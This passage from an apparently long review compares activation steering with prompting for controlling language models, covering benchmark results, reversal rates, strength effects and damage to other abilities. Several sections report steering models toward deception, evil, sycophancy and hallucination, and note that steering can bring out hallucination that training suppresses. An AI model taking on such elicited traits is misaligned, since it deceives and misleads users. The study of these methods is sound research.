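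GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts and the example replies, and also marked the results. If it rates its own style more highly, this could raise the scores of both prompting and the trained methods, and it is hard to say which would gain more. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) checked for such problems in a small trial with Danish bachelor students. The students gave some higher ratings than the model did, but there was no clear sign that the model favoured one method of guidance. Jørgensen and Hansen also found several replies that matched the target topic but still got 0 for the concept. Each such error makes the overall score 0, whatever the other ratings are.

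Their main subject is sparse autoencoders, which did especially badly in the original test, scoring 0.191 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to break activations down into thousands of features, ideally one per concept. Each feature has a direction that can serve as a steering vector, but someone first has to work out what the feature represents. AxBench took its concepts from labels that a language model wrote. If a label is wrong, steering with the feature fails even if the feature is useful.

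Jørgensen and Hansen labelled the features differently. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched each feature to the tag whose posts activated it most reliably. With the best 50 or so matches, steering scored close to the 0.6 or so that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still below prompting. The claim in their paper's subtitle, that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, is therefore true only if prompting is not counted as a baseline.

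The rebuttal is partial for other reasons too. Jørgensen and Hansen steered layers 17 and 32, not 20 and 31, and their topics were simpler than AxBench's concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the simpler topics. Jørgensen and Hansen chose each feature's strength from 20 replies instead of five. Wu and colleagues had already chosen strengths separately for each concept in AxBench, so the improvement is the larger number of replies, not the tuning for each feature that Jørgensen and Hansen present as a departure. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov support the general point. They selected features by their effect on the model's output, and Bao and colleagues list the resulting score on the original layer-20 subset as 0.546, almost three times the first result.

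Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. This is a good objection when testing whether researchers have identified the right direction inside a model, but it matters little to an operator choosing between the two methods, because the developer has already done that training.

### Personality traits and public figures

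AxBench mostly tests whether a model will bring up a subject. An operator is more likely to want a manner or a role, for which the comparison can give a different result. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, using difference-in-means vectors at layer 15. The prompts used a one-line template of "You are", a description of the persona and then the question. GPT-4.1 rated how clearly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

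| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak explain this by separating dispositions from knowledge. A trait such as extraversion affects how the model writes about anything, so a constant push in one direction may be enough. Speaking as Marie Curie requires different facts about her life and work for different questions. A written prompt contains her name, which the model can attend to whenever it needs those facts, while a fixed vector has to encode all of them in one direction.

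The explanation is plausible and fits the finding that constant vectors can't supply details that change between requests, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Bas and Novak steered only one layer and acknowledge that others might suit the difficult behaviours better. Their template is also most natural for a named person. "You are Marie Curie" is a good prompt, while a one-line description of a trait leaves more room for improvement.

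Results varied a lot within the categories. For hallucination, or making things up, steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting. Developers usually train models to avoid that behaviour, so a model may not follow a written request for it. Among style rules, steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

Steering's small lead on personality traits also looks less impressive given the low quality of its replies. Across all behaviours, steering had an average relevance of 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted. Its coherence was 49.3, against about 88 with prompting. These averages cover all the trials, possibly including some at excessive strengths, so they may not describe the replies that scored 90.8 for the trait. Even so, when only the trait is scored, a very extraverted reply can score highly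 without answering the question.

Heyman and Vandeputte avoid this problem by comparing the methods at equal coherence. For each steering method, they searched for the strength at which its replies were, on average, as coherent as the prompted ones. They then measured the trait (evil, sycophancy or hallucination), again on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Difference-in-means, one layer | Variable strength, every layer | Prompt |
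|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

The middle row uses the same model as Bas and Novak, and both teams built their difference-in-means vectors with the same published method. Yet Bas and Novak found the simple vector slightly ahead of prompting on misaligned behaviour, while Heyman and Vandeputte found it 65 points behind. The sets of behaviours differ somewhat, but two other differences probably matter more. Heyman and Vandeputte didn't let steering gain strength by making replies less coherent, and they used five written instructions for each trait, which an automated procedure had designed to bring it out. The simple vector's apparent lead seems to depend on ignoring coherence and using a weak prompt.

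The method that edits every layer, by contrast, matched prompting in the two Llama models and beat it by 12 points in Qwen, where the prompts worked less well. The evidence that steering can match a good prompt is strongest for character traits, provided the operator is willing to train the steering method.

### From a general aim to an exact word

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how precisely they specified a behaviour. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and features of language, with eight concepts at each of three levels of detail. In one example, the coarse aim is to express autonomy, the intermediate aim is to do so through self-directed choice, and the fine aim is to use the word "self-authored". GPT-4.1-mini rated concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4, and Xu and colleagues combined the ratings with a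 harmonic mean, as in AxBench.

These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three areas of behaviour.

| Method | Coarse | Intermediate | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

At the coarse level, the methods score about the same. At the fine level, difference-in-means does no better than not steering the model at all, and RePS loses more than a third of its score. In the text of their paper, Xu and colleagues report somewhat lower averages for steering (falling from 2.76 to 0.07 for difference-in-means and from 2.94 to 1.72 for RePS), but the pattern is the same. Prompting stays at around 3 throughout.

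They relate the decline to theories about levels of processing in the mind, but there may be a simpler explanation. A general aim such as autonomy affects the wording of a whole reply, so it shows up in the average difference between two sets of replies. The word "self-authored" appears only once or twice, so it contributes very little to an average over many tokens. RePS trains the vector to make the desired reply more likely, so a single decisive word can count for more. With a prompt, an exact word is if anything easier to produce than a general aim, since the model only has to copy it.

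The tie at the coarse level contrasts with AxBench, where difference-in-means scored less than a third as much as prompting on the same model. Xu and colleagues built their vectors from pairs of answers to the same question, with as few changes of wording as possible. That removes the mixture of authors and subjects that probably weakened the AxBench vectors. The two studies also used different concepts, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the better examples.

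Steering often scored higher than prompting on the concept rating alone. For coarse personality concepts, difference-in-means steering scored 3.16 and prompting 2.57. Counting relevance and fluency as well removed most of that lead, leaving 3.10 against 2.99. On AxBench, Heyman and Vandeputte's method likewise gets more of the concept into the reply but loses some relevance.

Prompting did better with the other two models, particularly when the prompt included examples. Xu and colleagues tested a second prompt with three pairs of good and bad answers, taken from the data used to train the vectors. This comparison is fairer than most because both methods learn from examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt with examples beat every steering method in all nine combinations of area and level, and in Qwen2.5-7B it did so in eight.

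### Format instructions, alone and combined with steering

A program can check whether a model obeyed a format instruction. IFEval is a set of such instructions, for example to write in lower case, avoid commas or produce JSON. Heyman and Vandeputte tested twelve types of IFEval instruction on four models. With no guidance, the replies happened to satisfy the instruction 7 to 12 per cent of the time. The difference-in-means steering method of Stolfo and colleagues raised this to between 20 and 39 per cent, while a written instruction raised it to between 62 and 86 per cent.

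Heyman and Vandeputte's trained methods came much closer to the written instruction. Their variable-strength method for every layer scored 69 per cent in Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B, 61 per cent in Mistral-7B and 72 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. It was within four points of the instruction in the first three models, but 14 points behind in Gemma-2-9B. For this task they trained the vectors to make successful replies more likely, because training them to match the prompted activations worked less well in most cases.

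An operator can also combine the two methods. The next table gives the share of replies that obeyed the instruction, with coherence out of 100 in brackets. The simple vector comes from Stolfo and colleagues, and the trained one is Heyman and Vandeputte's variable-strength vector for a single layer.

| Model | Instruction only | Instruction and simple vector | Instruction and trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
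| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% (84.6) | 81.7% (79.3) | 89.8% (82.2) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% (88.6) | 79.0% (84.0) | 83.2% (84.5) |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% (81.5) | 62.5% (80.6) | 85.5% (75.5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% (94.8) | 88.7% (94.6) | 93.1% (94.6) |

Adding the trained vector removed more than half of the failures in Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and about half in Gemma-2-2B. Even the simple vector, which does badly on its own, helped in every model, although the gain in Mistral-7B was tiny. The two methods can make up for each other's weaknesses here because the instruction specifies exactly what to do, including any number or phrase, and the vector makes the model more likely to do it. This agrees with Bigelow and colleagues' finding that steering and evidence in the prompt add up, so that the same amount of steering has its largest effect on a model that is already close to switching.

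Steering lowered coherence by up to six points, but hardly at all in Gemma-2-9B. Some of this drop may come from how the judge model rates unusual formats. In Phi-3-mini, the written instruction alone lowered coherence from 92.4 to 84.6. The judge may rate a reply as less coherent because it is entirely in capitals, in which case any method that makes a model follow more of these instructions will lose some points.

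That can't explain every loss. Heyman and Vandeputte state that the combination consistently improves accuracy over prompting alone, but their full results contain an exception. In Gemma-2-9B, adding trained constant vectors at every layer lowered accuracy from 85.7 to 84.8 per cent. The variable-strength version, also applied at every layer, raised it only to 87.6 per cent, while coherence fell from 94.8 to 80.0. Both versions were trained to produce the behaviour without an instruction, so adding them at full strength to a model that already has one may steer it too strongly. Heyman and Vandeputte kept the strength of their trained vectors at 1 in all these tests, and a lower setting might have preserved more coherence.

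## How often does each fail on a particular request?

Benchmark scores are averages over many replies, but a visitor to the health website gets only one. A method with a good average can still make that reply worse than it would have been with no guidance.

Suppose the operator adds a brevity vector and compares ten steered answers with the model's unguided answers to the same questions.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
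|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in length (words) | −90 | −80 | −70 | −60 | −60 | −50 | −40 | +20 | +30 | +50 | −35 |

With the vector, answers are 35 words shorter on average, but three of the ten got longer. The operator can find these failures only by comparing each answer with its unguided version. If a stronger setting doubled every change, answers would be 70 words shorter on average, but the last one would be 100 words longer.

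### Reversed effects in multiple-choice tests

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, counted such reversals in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each about a different behaviour, such as willingness to accept a change of goals. For every question they computed

score = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

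A logit is the raw number a model computes for a token before turning it into a probability, so this score is the log-odds between the two answers. If steering lowered the score, it had the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

They built difference-in-means vectors in seven ways, using examples that included the answer itself, an instruction for or against the behaviour, five worked examples, or any combination of these. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

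All seven kinds of vector raised the average score, but they lowered the score on about a third of the questions (29 to 43 per cent, depending on how the vector was built). Across datasets, this share ranged from 3 per cent to 50 per cent, and we would expect 50 per cent from a vector with no consistent effect.

No way of building the vector was clearly the best, even though vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Rewriting the examples evidently changes the vector substantially without making it more reliable, and the choice of behaviour matters much more.

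A move in the wrong direction may not change the answer. If the log-odds fall from 3 to 2.8, the probability of the desired answer relative to the other falls only from 95 to 94 per cent. The one-third figure therefore does not measure how many users would notice a worse reply. It also comes from one fairly old model.

Given this result, Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which a vector adds the same amount to the log-odds of every request, evidently holds only for averages. If it held for individual requests, either all of them would move the right way or none would.

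Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that the effect of steering varies greatly between inputs. They attributed part of this variation to spurious biases. For example, a vector might push the model towards the letter A as well as towards the intended behaviour, which would help on questions where A is the desired answer and do harm on the rest.

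### Which behaviours respond to a vector

Braun and colleagues found two measurements that predict which behaviours will respond well to steering. An operator can calculate both before steering, from the activations recorded while making the vector.

One is how well the individual examples agree with the vector. The toy brevity vector (3, −1) was the average of the differences (3, −2), (2, 0) and (4, −1). Their cosine similarities to the vector are 0.96, 0.95 and 1.00, which average 0.97. The differences (3, −5), (7, 3) and (−1, −1) have the same average and so give the same vector, but their similarities to it are 0.76, 0.75 and −0.45, which average only 0.35. For the third request in this second set, the instruction moved the activation roughly away from the vector, so adding the vector there would probably do the opposite of what the instruction did.

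The other measurement is how well the vector separates the two sets of examples. Braun and colleagues marked each activation's position along the line through the two averages and calculated

d′ = distance between the averages / typical spread within each set

If the averages are 10 apart and the spread is 2, d′ is 5 and the examples with and without the behaviour hardly overlap. If the spread is 10, d′ is 1 and many examples without the behaviour lie among those with it. Datasets with higher agreement and higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

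In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun argues that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. This is reasonable, but poor examples could produce the same scattered differences even if a good direction existed. The paper by Braun and colleagues allows for both explanations.

These predictors also work on newer models. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets. They measured steerability as the slope of the average score against steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the vector divided by the total variance within the two sets of examples. Its correlation with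 steerability was 0.76 overall and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the individual models. Agreement between the examples and the vector predicted steerability almost as well.

To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations with a known direction for the behaviour. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely difference-in-means recovered that direction. This suggests that many steering failures happen because the vector's direction is wrong from the start. Their steerability measure is an average, though, so an operator can use it to decide against steering a behaviour but not to identify the requests on which a vector will backfire.

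Some vectors have the opposite of the intended effect on average, rather than failing only on a minority of requests. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, tested difference-in-means vectors for four behaviours in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For three of the four, the average effect was reversed in at least one model. They attribute this to a small part of the vector, 1 to 5 per cent of its squared length, that lies along directions to which the model's output is extremely sensitive. Removing that part gave better results than the original vector in all 25 settings where they compared full replies. In one test of positive sentiment in Mistral-7B, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

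The improvement in full replies is more convincing than the count of reversals. Azizi and colleagues define a reversal by comparing the probabilities of a desired and an undesired first word under steering. Their formula, as printed, does not subtract the difference that existed before steering, so a model that already preferred the undesired word would count as reversed. Random vectors "reversed" 60 to 86 per cent of inputs in most settings, which suggests that the measure counts some existing preferences as reversals.

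Other kinds of steering are unreliable too. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva et al., 2025) tested three methods other than difference-in-means on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

### Turning up the strength

When steering has a weak effect, the obvious response is to increase its strength. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the results of doing so in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, using 1.4 million steered replies from Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They combined 150 concepts with 50 requests and many steering strengths. A judge model sorted the replies into three groups: those that lacked the concept, those that expressed it and still answered sensibly, and those that no longer answered sensibly.

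As steering strength increased, the share of successful replies rose and then fell. Over all the strengths tested, difference-in-means succeeded in 16 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. These averages include settings that were obviously too weak or too strong, so an operator who tuned the strength could do better. But the usable range differed a lot between concepts and somewhat between requests. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took replies from lacking the concept to making no sense.

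Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the outcome from activations during the first six tokens of a reply. It scored about 0.7, where 1 is perfect, on concepts it had not seen in training. This classifier applies to individual requests, unlike the predictors based on a whole dataset. An operator could use it to abandon a bad setting early, although it would still make a fair number of mistakes.

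Stronger steering can also remove reversals but make the reply worse. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at normal strengths. A strength of 8 almost always moved the log-odds in the intended direction, but the replies were often incoherent or off topic. This would still count as a success on a multiple-choice test that measures only the log-odds.

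Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give a mathematical reason for this. Later layers rescale activations to a standard size before using them. Suppose two requests have activations of (1, 5) and (4, 2), and the steering vector is (3, −1). At a strength of 100, the steered activations are (301, −95) and (304, −98), which point in almost the same direction, so they are nearly identical after rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as strength grows without limit, the model's predictions stop depending on the prompt and depend only on the vector.

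Steering works better at ordinary strengths. They tested twelve concepts on eleven models and found that, as strength increased, the presence of the concept mostly followed an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, with exceptions that included punctuation taking over the output. Their theory, derived for a much simplified model, also predicts that most tokens' probabilities peak at different strengths in different contexts. So a strength chosen for its average result will be too low for some requests and too high for others.

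### One vector with four effects

Turning up a steering vector makes sense if its direction represents a behaviour and its length represents the amount, and adding two vectors makes sense if their sum represents both behaviours. Hewitt (2026) constructed counterexamples to both assumptions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector to steer a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One task was to write with negative sentiment. At each strength, the model performed the assigned task and not the other three. An operator who increased the strength from one of these settings to the next would get a different behaviour rather than more of the same one.

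In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each worked for their own task. Their sum steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. If such a pair occurred in practice, an operator could find that a brevity vector and a politeness vector each worked when tested separately, but get unrelated behaviour when using them together.

Hewitt optimised these vectors to have these properties, so they show that the model can process a direction very non-linearly, but not how often an ordinary vector would behave like this. The S-curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for difference-in-means vectors suggest that such behaviour is uncommon, at least for one vector at moderate strengths.

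Hewitt anticipates the objection that trained vectors are unnatural and replies that an average of activations is odd too. He also points out that trained vectors steer better, which matches their lead on AxBench. This is a fair point against treating difference-in-means as the only real test of the hypothesis. Still, most people who train a vector are not trying to hide three other behaviours in it, so I would take the experiments as a reason to test steering rather than abandon it. A vector that passes a test at one strength may still fail at another, and two vectors that pass separately may fail when added together.

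### When a written instruction fails

Written instructions fail often too. *DIAL* (2026), which introduces a steering method of the same name, also reports results for written instructions alone on the 541 prompts of IFEval. A reply passes only if it meets every checkable requirement in its prompt. With written instructions, the pass rate ranged from 53 per cent in Ministral-8B to 83 per cent in LFM2.5-1.2B. The other four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 62 and 74 per cent. Without the instructions, none of the six passed more than 10 per cent of the time.

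On these figures, at most 10 per cent of replies met the requirements by luck without the instructions. Only those could have been reversals, where adding the instructions made the model break requirements it had otherwise met. When prompting failed, it was usually because the instruction had too little effect.

Braun and colleagues counted every fall in the log-odds of the desired answer, including those too small to change the answer. A written instruction might also cause such small falls, but a pass-or-fail test would not detect them. The results therefore don't show that prompting reverses a third as often as steering.

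The all-or-nothing rule matters for system prompts because they commonly contain many instructions. Suppose a model follows each instruction 90 per cent of the time and its failures are independent. It will follow two instructions together 81 per cent of the time, five 59 per cent of the time and ten 35 per cent of the time. These figures are a rough guide, since real failures are unlikely to be independent. Some instructions compete, and some requests are hard in every respect. Even so, a model that usually follows each instruction can often fail to follow the whole list. The same arithmetic would apply to several steering vectors used together, which might also interfere with one another.

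A prompt's wording also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, Heyman and Vandeputte's purpose-built instructions brought out undesirable traits far more strongly than Bas and Novak's one-line template did. The tests were not identical, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a good reason to test several versions of a prompt before concluding that prompting doesn't work.

### Following an instruction by degrees

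An operator may want an instruction to have only part of its usual effect. *DIAL* gives the example of a user who asks how vaccines work, adds "Keep it short" and gets an answer that is too short. The user could ask for a specific number of words, but there is no such unit for how humorous an answer is or how much it sounds like Shakespeare.

A prompt can state how strongly the model should follow an instruction. *DIAL* tested this by giving Gemma-2-9B a level between 0 (ignore the instruction) and 2 (follow it strongly), but this did not give fine control. Ordinary steering strength can be adjusted smoothly, but Fan and colleagues found that the replies don't always change smoothly with it. The examples used to make a steering vector typically either show a behaviour or don't, so they don't show what a partial version would look like.

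DIAL gets its intermediate levels from the model's own predictions. At each point in a reply, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token twice, once with the instruction in its context and once without. The method then mixes the two:

teacher probability ∝ (probability without)^(1−s) × (probability with)^s

Here s is the level of adherence, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A level of 1 reproduces ordinary prompting, lower levels weaken the instruction, and higher levels exaggerate it.

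Suppose the model has finished the first sentence about vaccines and must either stop or go on. If its probability of stopping is 20 per cent without the instruction and 60 per cent with it (both figures are invented), the mixture gives these results.

| Level s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of stopping | 20% | 38% | 60% | 79% | 90% |

This mixture could guide the model directly, but it requires two runs of the model for every token, so the next step is to train an adapter, a small network attached to one layer, to produce the same effect in a single run. The adapter receives the instruction and the level, while the model receives only the request. On Gemma-2-9B, the adapter has 20.6 million parameters, and the main model's weights don't change.

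During training, the steered model writes a reply at a randomly chosen level between 0.5 and 2. The teacher calculates its probabilities at every point in that reply, and training adjusts the adapter to bring the steered model's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Because the model trains on its own replies, it learns how to continue the kinds of sentence it actually writes. The process needs requests and instructions, but no example replies or judge.

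For each token, the adapter attends to the stored activations of the instruction and to the 16 most recent steered activations. From these it computes a direction u and a threshold τ, which depends on the level. If the current activation already reaches the threshold along u, the adapter leaves it alone. Otherwise it makes up the shortfall:

h′ = h + (τ − u·h)u

If u·h is 2 and the threshold is 5, the adapter adds 3 units of u. A final step can shrink the result back towards its original length. Heyman and Vandeputte's method also varies the strength from token to token, but it uses a fixed direction for each behaviour. DIAL computes a new direction from the text of each instruction, so a detail such as "three sections" can in principle influence the edit.

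Average scores rise steadily with the level. On 100 AxBench concepts that were new to the adapter, Gemma-2-9B's concept rating rose from 0.20 out of 2 at level 0.5 to 1.42 at level 2. Prompting scored 1.29, which DIAL matched at level 1.5. On seven personas, also new to the adapter, the same model scored 12 out of 100 with no guidance, 76 at level 1 and 91 at level 2, compared with 93 for prompting.

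The effect can vary from reply to reply even when the average is steady. An average concept rating of 1 could mean that every reply expresses the concept moderately, or that half express it fully and half not at all. Only the first would suit an operator who wants every answer to be slightly Shakespearean.

The rise is less regular for IFEval's checkable requirements. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the reply met every requirement.

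| Model | Written instruction | DIAL, level 0.5 | Level 1 | Level 1.5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 50.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 24.0 | 48.1 | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.6 | 17.7 | 41.6 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 61.7 | 13.7 | 33.3 | 39.9 | 43.3 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 83.4 | 37.9 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 53.4 | 9.4 | 29.6 | 42.3 | 40.9 |

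The small drops at level 2 amount to about three of the 541 prompts for Qwen and about eight for Ministral, so they may be due to chance. DIAL conveys enough of the instruction to do far better than no guidance, but at every level it fails on more prompts than the written instruction does, and that gap is not due to chance.

Combining prompting and steering helps in most models, though a higher steering level is not always better. Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.6 per cent with the written instruction alone and 78.0 per cent when steering at level 0.5 was added. Its score fell at each higher level, to 71.2 per cent at level 2. In Qwen2.5-7B, the combination never beat the instruction alone. At level 2 it improved compliance with local requirements, such as including a particular word, but reduced compliance with requirements on the whole reply, such as its length.

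## What happens to the model's other abilities?

Guidance can achieve its aim and still make the answer less useful. Bao and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B towards "programming constructs and data structures" and asked it for the total cost of a food delivery. The model wrote a Python program that would have produced the right total, $29, but it never stated the total. A judge looking only for the concept would still approve this response.

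A fair comparison of prompts and vectors again requires equal effect. Suppose a prompt makes 60 per cent of answers brief and lowers accuracy by 1 point, while a vector makes 90 per cent brief and lowers accuracy by 8. The vector may be more harmful, or its strength may be set higher. To find out, the operator would have to reduce the strength until the vector also made 60 per cent of answers brief, and then compare accuracy. Alternatively, researchers can hold coherence equal and compare the effects, as Heyman and Vandeputte did for character traits.

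In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, varying the strength wherever a method allowed it. They plotted how much of an AxBench concept the replies contained against a combined measure of side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. No activation steering method got more of the concept into replies than an LLM-written prompt without also causing more side effects.

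The methods included Heyman and Vandeputte's variable-strength vectors, which had slightly outscored prompting on AxBench, but AxBench's score does not measure whether the model can still do mathematics. The result does depend on how Yang and colleagues weighted the side effects. Steering also keeps one advantage, since an operator who accepts the damage can push the effect beyond what the prompt achieves.

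### Maths problems with an unrelated subject

Bao and colleagues tested the model's other abilities with short versions of two standard tests, GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects). They made the model include an AxBench concept, such as the programming constructs above, in its answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 50 concepts. The vectors are the ones trained to make example replies more likely (the language-modelling objective).

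| Model and test | No guidance | Prompt | Full-sequence steering | Prompt-only steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, maths | 79.0 | 61.0 | 10.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, maths | 93.0 | 88.6 | 8.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, maths | 97.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 78.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | 54.0 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 52.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 74.0 | 62.1 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | 74.0 | 63.8 | 41.1 | 58.4 |

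Prompting also lowered the two larger models' MMLU scores by 10 to 12 points and the smallest model's maths score by 18 points, so any attempt to work an irrelevant subject into an answer probably causes some loss. Full-sequence steering did far more damage and left all three models almost unable to do the maths.

The marking exaggerates the loss a little, because Bao and colleagues counted a maths reply as wrong if it contained correct code but not the numerical answer. But only about a quarter of the concepts they used with Qwen concern code, so this can't explain a score of 6.6. The standard deviation between concepts was also only 3.3 points, which means full-sequence steering ruined the maths for practically every concept.

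The maths replies were also rated out of 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept. In Qwen, full-sequence and prompt-only steering both had a concept rating of 1.02, but 6.6 per cent of answers were correct with full-sequence steering and 78.2 per cent with prompt-only steering. The written prompt did better on both measures, with a concept rating of 1.55 and 93.4 per cent of answers correct. In Gemma-2-9B, prompt-only steering had a concept rating of only 0.51, against 0.96 for full-sequence steering, so part of its advantage in accuracy there may reflect a weaker effect.

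Halving the strength of the full-sequence vector brought Qwen's maths score back up to 82.0, but largely by giving up the steering effect. Bao and colleagues measured that effect on requests that told the model to avoid the concept, where halving the vector's strength cut its AxBench score from 0.91 to 0.15.

### Cutting the working short

An operator may want to change how a model reasons rather than what it talks about. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often stop to check a step, typically in a paragraph that begins with "Wait". In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a vector that makes Qwen3-1.7B skip many of these checks.

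The vector comes from edited descriptions of activations. One trained model describes an activation in words, and another turns the description back into an activation. Vitenko took 35 points in a single solution, each just before the model expressed doubt about its work. At each point, he replaced the description's prediction of what would come next with a prediction that the solution would simply continue. He then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and averaged the differences. When the model solves a new problem, the software adds this vector at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens, scaled to the same length as the activation.

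For comparison, Vitenko used the system prompt "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." The table shows results on the full GSM8K test, with changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Questions | Accuracy, unguided | Tokens saved, VERS | Accuracy change, VERS | Tokens saved, prompt | Accuracy change, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,319 | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 | 34.9% | −0.09 |
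| 997 easy ones | 99.1% | 42.6% | −1.03 | 36.6% | −0.98 |
| Other 322 | 63.3% | 51.0% | −0.16 | 32.1% | +2.64 |

On easy questions, which the model had solved in all four earlier attempts, VERS cut somewhat more text than the prompt did, with about the same small loss of accuracy. On harder questions, the prompt made the model more accurate as well as briefer, and VERS was 2.8 points less accurate than the prompt (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 5.4). VERS still cut far more text, so the two weren't compared at equal effect. Even so, an operator who cares about correct answers to hard questions might do better with a one-line prompt.

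On MATH-500, a harder set, VERS cut token use by 31.3 per cent and accuracy by 3.05 points, while the prompt cut token use by 23.9 per cent and accuracy by 1.75 points. With VERS, accuracy did not fall on the easiest of the five difficulty levels but fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. On competition problems, it fell by 3 to 7 points in models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters.

The vector could have caused these losses by suppressing checks as intended, without garbling anything, because some checks find real mistakes. In a separate test, Vitenko took the model's answer as final once it had stayed the same four times in a row. Accuracy was 13.7 points lower than when the model carried on thinking. However, Vitenko's tests don't separate the effect of suppressing checks from the vector's other side effects.

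As a control, he added three random vectors of the same magnitude at the same places. They lengthened replies to MATH-500 by 5 to 8 per cent and replies to the easy questions by 0 to 19 per cent. Accuracy on both sets stayed within 0.4 points of the unguided model's. The reduction in reply length therefore depends on the vector's direction and not merely on disturbing the model.

### A more humorous answer, and a wrong one

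Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a user's description of a behaviour, picks features from a sparse autoencoder and sets their strengths. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with putting the same request in the prompt, using 14 behaviours, such as humorous, concise or empathetic, and 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence on scales that go up to 5.

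| Model | Measure | No guidance | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| | Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| | Correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| | Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| | Correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

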